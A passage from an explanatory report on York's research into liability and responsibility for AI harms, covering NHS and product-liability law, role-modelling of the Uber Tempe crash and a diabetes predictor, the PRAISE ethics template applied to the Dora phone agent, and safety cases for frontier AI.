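A patient can also claim against a hospital without starting from the doctor's fault. An NHS trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, so, according to the Taskforce, it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in an AI tool. The patient would presumably still have to show that somebody had been careless. A trust found liable could seek a contribution from the developer, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains. This would take some pressure off doctors, but Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) still advises them to record why they used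 a tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it.

### Information instead of recommendations

One response is to change the software. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, recommend that medical AI give doctors information, such as the risk that a patient's womb will rupture, but not recommend a treatment until the government has revised product liability. They would then want developers to share liability with doctors, who would not be exempt. They call this arrangement "clinician responsibility plus".

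The proposal came from the Shared CAIRE project. Its researchers invented three cases about diabetes and three about caesareans, and asked experienced doctors to hold consultations with actors playing the patients. The doctors used a realistic mock-up of an AI tool, with no working model behind it. The team compared six arrangements, including one with no AI, one with a bare recommendation, one with information only and two in which the AI talked to the patient. Each doctor tried three of the arrangements. Other doctors then read the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were acceptable, as a rough imitation of the legal test for negligence.

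The doctors generally preferred the information-only version. They liked being given statistics they would otherwise have had to look up, and disliked simple answers to complicated questions. They found recommendations they disagreed with unsettling, and one doctor said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." By contrast, 54% of the 929 doctors in an Alan Turing Institute survey said they would be confident ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with, though doing this with a patient in the room seems to be harder than imagining it.

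The white paper also cites research in which jurors thought it more reasonable for a doctor to accept AI advice, even unusual advice, than to reject it. If doctors expect courts to judge them this way, they may follow the software to protect themselves. However, judges decide almost all negligence cases in England without a jury, so the finding may not apply there.

Doctors' preference for information is good evidence of what they find comfortable, but weaker evidence that the proposal would protect them legally. A misleading risk score can cause an injury as easily as a bad recommendation can, and the 1987 Act probably excludes the software in either case. The line between information and recommendation is also not very clear. A tool that displays a 5% risk for one option and a 0.1% risk for another has more or less made a recommendation. One doctor complained of feeling guilty and exposed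 when disagreeing with the tool. That complaint is labelled as being about the information-only version, which suggests that removing the recommendation does not remove the pressure. Lawton and colleagues had already conceded in 2024 that such designs might not remove liability. Their better argument is that it is fairer for doctors to accept liability for a decision they understand and have really made.

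Patients could be significantly worse off without the software's recommendations if it is better than the doctor. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz notes that AI increasingly outperforms doctors at specific diagnostic tasks, and considers when doctors may, must or must not rely on it. The Taskforce likewise thinks that a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. Lawton, Porter and Habli do not say that recommendations will never be valuable, but hospitals that followed their advice would have to wait for the law to change, perhaps for years.

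### The law in late 2026

That change has begun. In December 2025 the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission, which recommends law reform to Parliament, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. As the Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out, it provisionally proposes to:

- include software and AI systems in the definition of a product, even when a supplier delivers them by download;
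- let courts presume a defect, unless the producer shows otherwise, when the evidence is exceptionally difficult;
- clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product.

These proposals deal with most of the problems that Lawton and colleagues identified. But the Commission would keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products, so developers might still escape liability by relying on the state of scientific knowledge. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate.

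The European Union has moved faster, and its member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement a new Product Liability Directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* The directive covers software and allows courts to presume a defect in some cases. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. Because of Brexit, the new directive does not apply in Great Britain, but Northern Ireland is due to adopt it by the same deadline, as CMS's *Product Liability reform* explains. A patient in Belfast may therefore soon have a claim against a software developer that a patient in Leeds does not.

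York's ideas resemble some of this official thinking, but it is hard to credit York with much of it. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. That is close to the liability-sink argument, but many others have made the same complaint. The Law Commission's project page does not mention York. Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* lists the six drafters and eight expert advisers of the Taskforce's statement, and Morgan is not among them.

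Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, has used the term "liability sink" in its own warnings about AI. It is not an independent adopter of the term, since the Medical Protection Society funded Lawton and colleagues through Shared CAIRE, and its foundation supported the 2025 white paper. The best-known York work on liability shares people and ideas with AR-TAS, but it was funded by an organisation with an interest in limiting what doctors are held responsible for.

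## Responsibility and ethics in assurance cases

Drivers and doctors often become liability sinks before an accident happens, because other people have left them risks to manage. AR-TAS researchers developed a way to diagram these arrangements so that engineers could notice and change them. Ryan and colleagues set out the method in *What's my role?*, a December 2023 preprint, and revised it in *Evidencing responsibility* in 2025. The AR-TAS grant and York's partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation supported both papers.

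Many engineers already record responsibilities in a RACI matrix, a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each task in a project. Ryan and colleagues think the matrix is too simple for machine learning, where the data, the software tools and the finished system may come from different organisations. It is also little help in establishing legal liability.

### Modelling roles

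A team of engineers, lawyers and specialists in the field draws an initial model of how everyone should work together. It lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved, the tasks and duties of each, and resources such as databases, warnings and software tools. Arrows show who has each task, who uses each resource and who has authority over whom. The model covers both the system's development and its use, because a fault in the training data may not matter until a doctor relies on the result.

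They then look for failures using guidewords, prompts like those in the sepsis work. Ryan and colleagues adapted them to responsibilities:

| Guideword | Example of a question |
| --- | --- |
| Insufficient | Did the company assess the risks, but not thoroughly enough? |
| Late | Does the warning leave the driver time to brake? |
| Missing | Does anybody check the software tools? |
| Misassigned | Does this person have the training to do the task? |
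| Overloaded | Does the doctor have too many things to check? |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Could two people doing the same job get in each other's way? |

For each plausible failure, the team draws an "analysed model" to show how roles turn into other kinds of responsibility. Suppose a car's software warns its safety driver of a collision too late. The software becomes causally responsible, but York's framework doesn't allow an AI system to be morally responsible or legally liable. The driver may become morally responsible or legally liable for braking late, even though the late warning contributed. The team can then assign someone to improve the warning before the car goes on the road.

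### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to a Volvo. The software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian and lost the information about their path each time, so it could not predict where they were going in time to warn the safety driver. The system had limited ability to brake, so Uber relied on the driver to intervene. The driver was distracted and reacted too late.

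Ryan and colleagues worked backwards from the official accident report and the later court case. They treated all of the following as possible causes:

| Finding | Actor | Legal outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention to the road | Safety driver | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of the driver's attention | Uber | Not tested in court |
| Limited risk analysis | Uber | Not tested in court |
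| Deactivation of an automatic braking system | Uber | Not tested in court |
| Lack of a safety culture | Uber | Not tested in court |
| Illegal crossing of the road | Pedestrian | None |
| Lack of state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | None |

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with the victim's family out of court without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a "missed opportunity" to test the civil law. Only the driver was convicted, after pleading guilty in 2023.

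The model connects the driver's failure to the other failures. Uber's weak risk analysis gave its engineers poor safety requirements, which contributed to the late warning. Uber also underestimated "automation complacency", people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine once they trust it, and did not properly check whether its drivers were watching the road. This does not excuse the driver, whose job was to watch, but Uber had several opportunities to make the driver's mistake less likely or less dangerous.

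The diagrams explain this well, though they mostly rearrange what investigators had already found. A harder test would be whether Uber's engineers could have used the method to identify these problems in 2017. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight, which is why they included a second example.

### From blame to answerability

The two papers disagree about Uber's moral responsibility. In 2023, Ryan and colleagues used the categories of attributability and accountability. They considered the poor safety culture morally attributable to Uber, but they marked the company as only a cause of the limited risk analysis. They reasoned that the limited analysis may not have been voluntary, because Uber feared for its survival and its staff felt unable to raise safety concerns. This result is strange because the pressure came largely from inside the company, and Uber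 would partly escape moral responsibility through its treatment of its own employees.

In 2025, Ryan and colleagues based moral responsibility on answerability instead. An actor is answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on their reasons. On this account, Uber is answerable for the risk analysis. Its staff can cite the pressure when they explain themselves, but it is still appropriate to ask them for a justification.

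The change also came from talking to safety practitioners. Good safety practice depends on a "just culture", in which people report mistakes and concerns without fearing unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues decided their earlier categories could be "overly condemnatory and restrictive" in that setting. Every safety-critical system has some remaining risk, so an accident does not prove that the engineers were careless. The engineers may still owe people an explanation. The Edinburgh project in the same funding programme had started from a similar idea.

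Answerability suits engineers better than blame does, but it is not yet very precise. Ryan and colleagues require moral agency and some causal contribution for answerability, but leave for future work the criteria for distinguishing someone who is answerable from someone who is merely a cause. They also expect lawyers to use safety cases as evidence after accidents. An engineer who knows this may be less candid, even if the company says it has a just culture. York's researchers have also not settled on one vocabulary, since *Unravelling responsibility for AI* kept the terms attributability and accountability.

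### The diabetes predictor

For the second example, Ryan and colleagues looked for problems before any accident. They were developing a tool to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of developing a related condition, or of having an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A doctor would use it as a second opinion during a consultation and could ignore it.

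The tool learned from records that many clinics had kept over the years. Among patients whose level of deprivation was known, about 20 times more records came from less deprived patients than from more deprived ones. The more deprived patients also had more missing data, about 15% compared with 5%. The tool may therefore make more mistakes about them. The researchers are not sure why the records differ, but clinics may test and report differently, and people in deprived areas may find it harder to get care.

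It is hard to hold anybody responsible for these gaps. Clinical staff kept the records to treat patients, not to train AI, and one missed blood test makes almost no difference to the database. Ryan and colleagues therefore added a task, "compensation for bias", and gave it to the developer. The developer has the skills to estimate missing values (imputation) and can tell doctors and regulators about any bias that remains. Doctors would then know to be more careful with predictions for deprived patients.

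This allocation is sensible because the developer can do more about the problem than any one clinic. But imputation works better for filling gaps in patients' records than for making up for patients who are absent from the data. If the estimates rely mainly on data from less deprived people, they could repeat the bias they are meant to correct.

Telling doctors about the bias may not protect them either. A doctor who knows that the tool is unreliable for some patients has less excuse for following a bad prediction. In the revised model, the doctor is still answerable for the wrong treatment, potentially liable, and in effect a liability sink. Because the tool is opaque, no one can be certain that the gaps in the data led to a particular wrong prediction, which would make it harder to shift liability to the developer.

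In the 2023 analysis, the same pattern appeared with other faults. When the tool gave a wrong prediction or an unhelpful explanation, the suggested remedies mostly involved the doctor talking to the patient and relying on clinical expertise. Ryan and colleagues noticed that this could overload doctors and lengthen consultations, so the tool would increase the doctors' burden of risk. It is useful to discover this before deployment, but the diagram does not ensure that hospitals will provide longer appointments.

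Experts who discussed the method with the team liked it, but Ryan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a formal study with safety practitioners in industry, or a trial on a real safety case, "would be valuable". So far they had applied it to an accident with well-known causes and to a tool of their own. They would also like to revisit the diabetes model if the tool ever contributes to an accident, to see whether they had anticipated the problem.

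### PRAISE

Even when a system is safe and everyone knows their role, one group can get most of the benefits while another bears most of the risk. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) tried to address this in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* by extending assurance cases from safety to ethics. They called their template PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance). The work had the same two funding sources as the role-modelling papers.

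The top claim is that using a particular system, for its intended purpose and in its intended setting, will be ethically acceptable. This means that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to use it, a test based on an idea developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection is not reasonable if the people making it are only seeking an advantage for themselves and would not accept the same reasoning from others.

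Four of the principles in PRAISE come from medical ethics, and transparency supports them. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary fleet of driverless taxis that carry passengers from a city's main railway station:

| Principle | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficence | Who benefits? | Passengers might travel more cheaply, and residents might have cleaner air. |
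| Non-maleficence | Who might suffer unjustified harm? | A taxi could injure pedestrians, and its cameras could invade their privacy. |
| Respect for human autonomy | Who loses control over what happens to them? | A lone passenger at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. |
| Justice | Is the overall distribution fair? | Human taxi drivers might lose work and get nothing in return. |
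| Transparency | Can people check these claims? | Investigators might need to know why developers changed the training data. |

For each affected group, the people building the case record the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy. They need evidence of how likely and how important the benefits and risks are, and a plan to monitor them. They then consider justice in three steps:

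1. **Remove unacceptable combinations.** No group should bear only risk, or bear risk for a tiny benefit without compensation, or have its autonomy unduly limited. If the team cannot fix this, nobody should deploy the system.
2. **Check existing inequalities.** For example, the taxis might be convenient for most people but inaccessible to some disabled passengers.
3. **Agree on changes.** Experts and affected people, or their representatives, compare their judgements about the case with ethical principles and practical facts, and propose adjustments until everyone can accept the result. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of process "reflective equilibrium".

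In the taxi example, the council might agree to publish air-quality data and reconsider the service if the air got worse. Taxi drivers might get retraining or other work.

Luke Munn argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, toothless and isolated from engineering practice. Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its main terms and gives people a way to reason about conflicts between them. They also expect companies to take ethics more seriously as regulators adopt similar principles. The first reply is fairly convincing, but the second depends on what regulators do, since companies can ignore the findings of a voluntary template.

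Porter and colleagues think measurement is the main practical difficulty. They have no established way to measure psychological harm or limits on autonomy, or to decide how much of either is tolerable. They also leave open how far the analysis should extend, for instance to miners who supply the raw materials or to future generations. A company could make its system look more acceptable by considering fewer people. To stop powerful participants from dominating, Porter and colleagues recommend including representatives of the most vulnerable groups and an independent person such as an ethicist.

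### Trying PRAISE on Dora

Dora, an AI telephone agent made by Ufonia, an AR-TAS partner, was the first real system to which York applied PRAISE. Dora phones patients, often after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter et al., 2023) reported interim findings from the case study, which the AR-TAS grant and AAIP funded. At the time, 12 NHS trusts had commissioned Dora.

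Good evidence of Dora's benefits already existed. Judged against an eye doctor who did not know its decisions, Dora caught 94% of patients with a possible problem (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 86% of the others (its specificity). In a review of 742 completed calls, 445 patients (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. In another study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

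Over four workshops, Kaas and colleagues found that patients and the developer had received more attention than frontline clinicians. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little chance to refuse. They can intervene before the process begins, but not easily once Dora is calling 80 patients at once. If Dora handles the simple cases, clinicians may burn out from seeing only difficult ones, and trainees may lose useful practice. Clinicians may also become the "moral crumple zone", blamed when something goes wrong even though they had little control over it. But they may gain time for skilled work, if their hospital lets them use it that way.

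Some patients might also be worse off, including those who have complicated needs, are uncomfortable on the telephone or do not speak English as a first language. Patients who cannot use Dora can still benefit from it in some ways. On one cataract pathway, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four, because staff had more time. Kaas and colleagues suggested offering patients a human call or a number to ring with concerns, and wanted hospitals to clarify clinicians' responsibilities.

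The exercise was useful because Dora's accuracy figures would not show any of these problems. However, the exercise did not establish that Dora was ethically acceptable. The researchers found no clear case of an unacceptable combination of benefits and risks, but this finding assumed that the limits on clinicians' autonomy were not "undue", and they had not decided what "undue" meant.

The workshop participants were also a narrow group. Three of the paper's six authors worked for Ufonia, and the team had not yet included patient representatives, frontline clinicians or regulators. This is a serious limitation for a method that asks what affected people could reasonably reject. Kaas and colleagues planned further workshops with a wider group.

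### The responsibility argument

PRAISE is the most complete ethical argument from AR-TAS, but it is not the promised responsibility assurance case. Porter and colleagues left responsibility out of their principles because they thought it too complex, particularly in law. They expected a separate responsibility argument could eventually connect to PRAISE. Later in 2023, Ryan and colleagues planned a safety case framework that would incorporate their models of roles.

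By 2025 the plan had become more modest. *Evidencing responsibility* presents the models as evidence inside an ordinary safety case, where the top claim is still that the system is safe. An engineer could use the models to show that the team had looked for missing tasks and assigned someone to deal with them. The team would not have to prove that its allocation of responsibility is complete. But the paper has no template for arguing that the allocation is sufficient, so a regulator would have to judge that without much guidance.

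### The BIG Argument and frontier AI

York's later work combined the ethical and technical arguments. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a "balanced, integrated and grounded" approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (March 2025), after AR-TAS was due to end. The approach is balanced because it considers safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it joins social and technical evidence, and grounded because it builds on established safety practice.

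The approach brings together PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS. For a driverless taxi, the AMLAS case for the vision software would be part of the SACE case for the whole vehicle, which would support the PRAISE claim that the service does no unjustified harm. This makes it harder for a company to present a good test score as proof that people should accept the service.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *The BIG Argument* also applies the approach to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. PRAISE begins with an intended purpose and setting, but people use the same general-purpose model for homework, programming and medical questions, so its developer cannot list everyone it will affect. A hospital could still build a case for one use, but it would need evidence from the developer about dangerous behaviour that the hospital's own tests might miss. The role-modelling method does not yet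 cover general-purpose models, because Ryan and colleagues limited it to physical systems with AI designed for a specific task.

Safety cases have become popular among frontier developers, but York's contribution to this was limited. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research priority in 2024. Most of this work builds on papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, who borrowed the idea from older industries. York has had some indirect influence, because this literature cites a 2016 review of safety cases that Habli co-wrote.

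There is much more evidence of use for some of York's methods than for others. Researchers outside York used AMLAS to build the safety case for pedestrian emergency braking. Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing assurance cases that York developed in the 1990s, is widely used in industry. PRAISE also uses this notation. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* describes PRAISE as part of a suite of "industry applied" methods, but the example it gives is the Dora study, which York carried out with one of its project partners.
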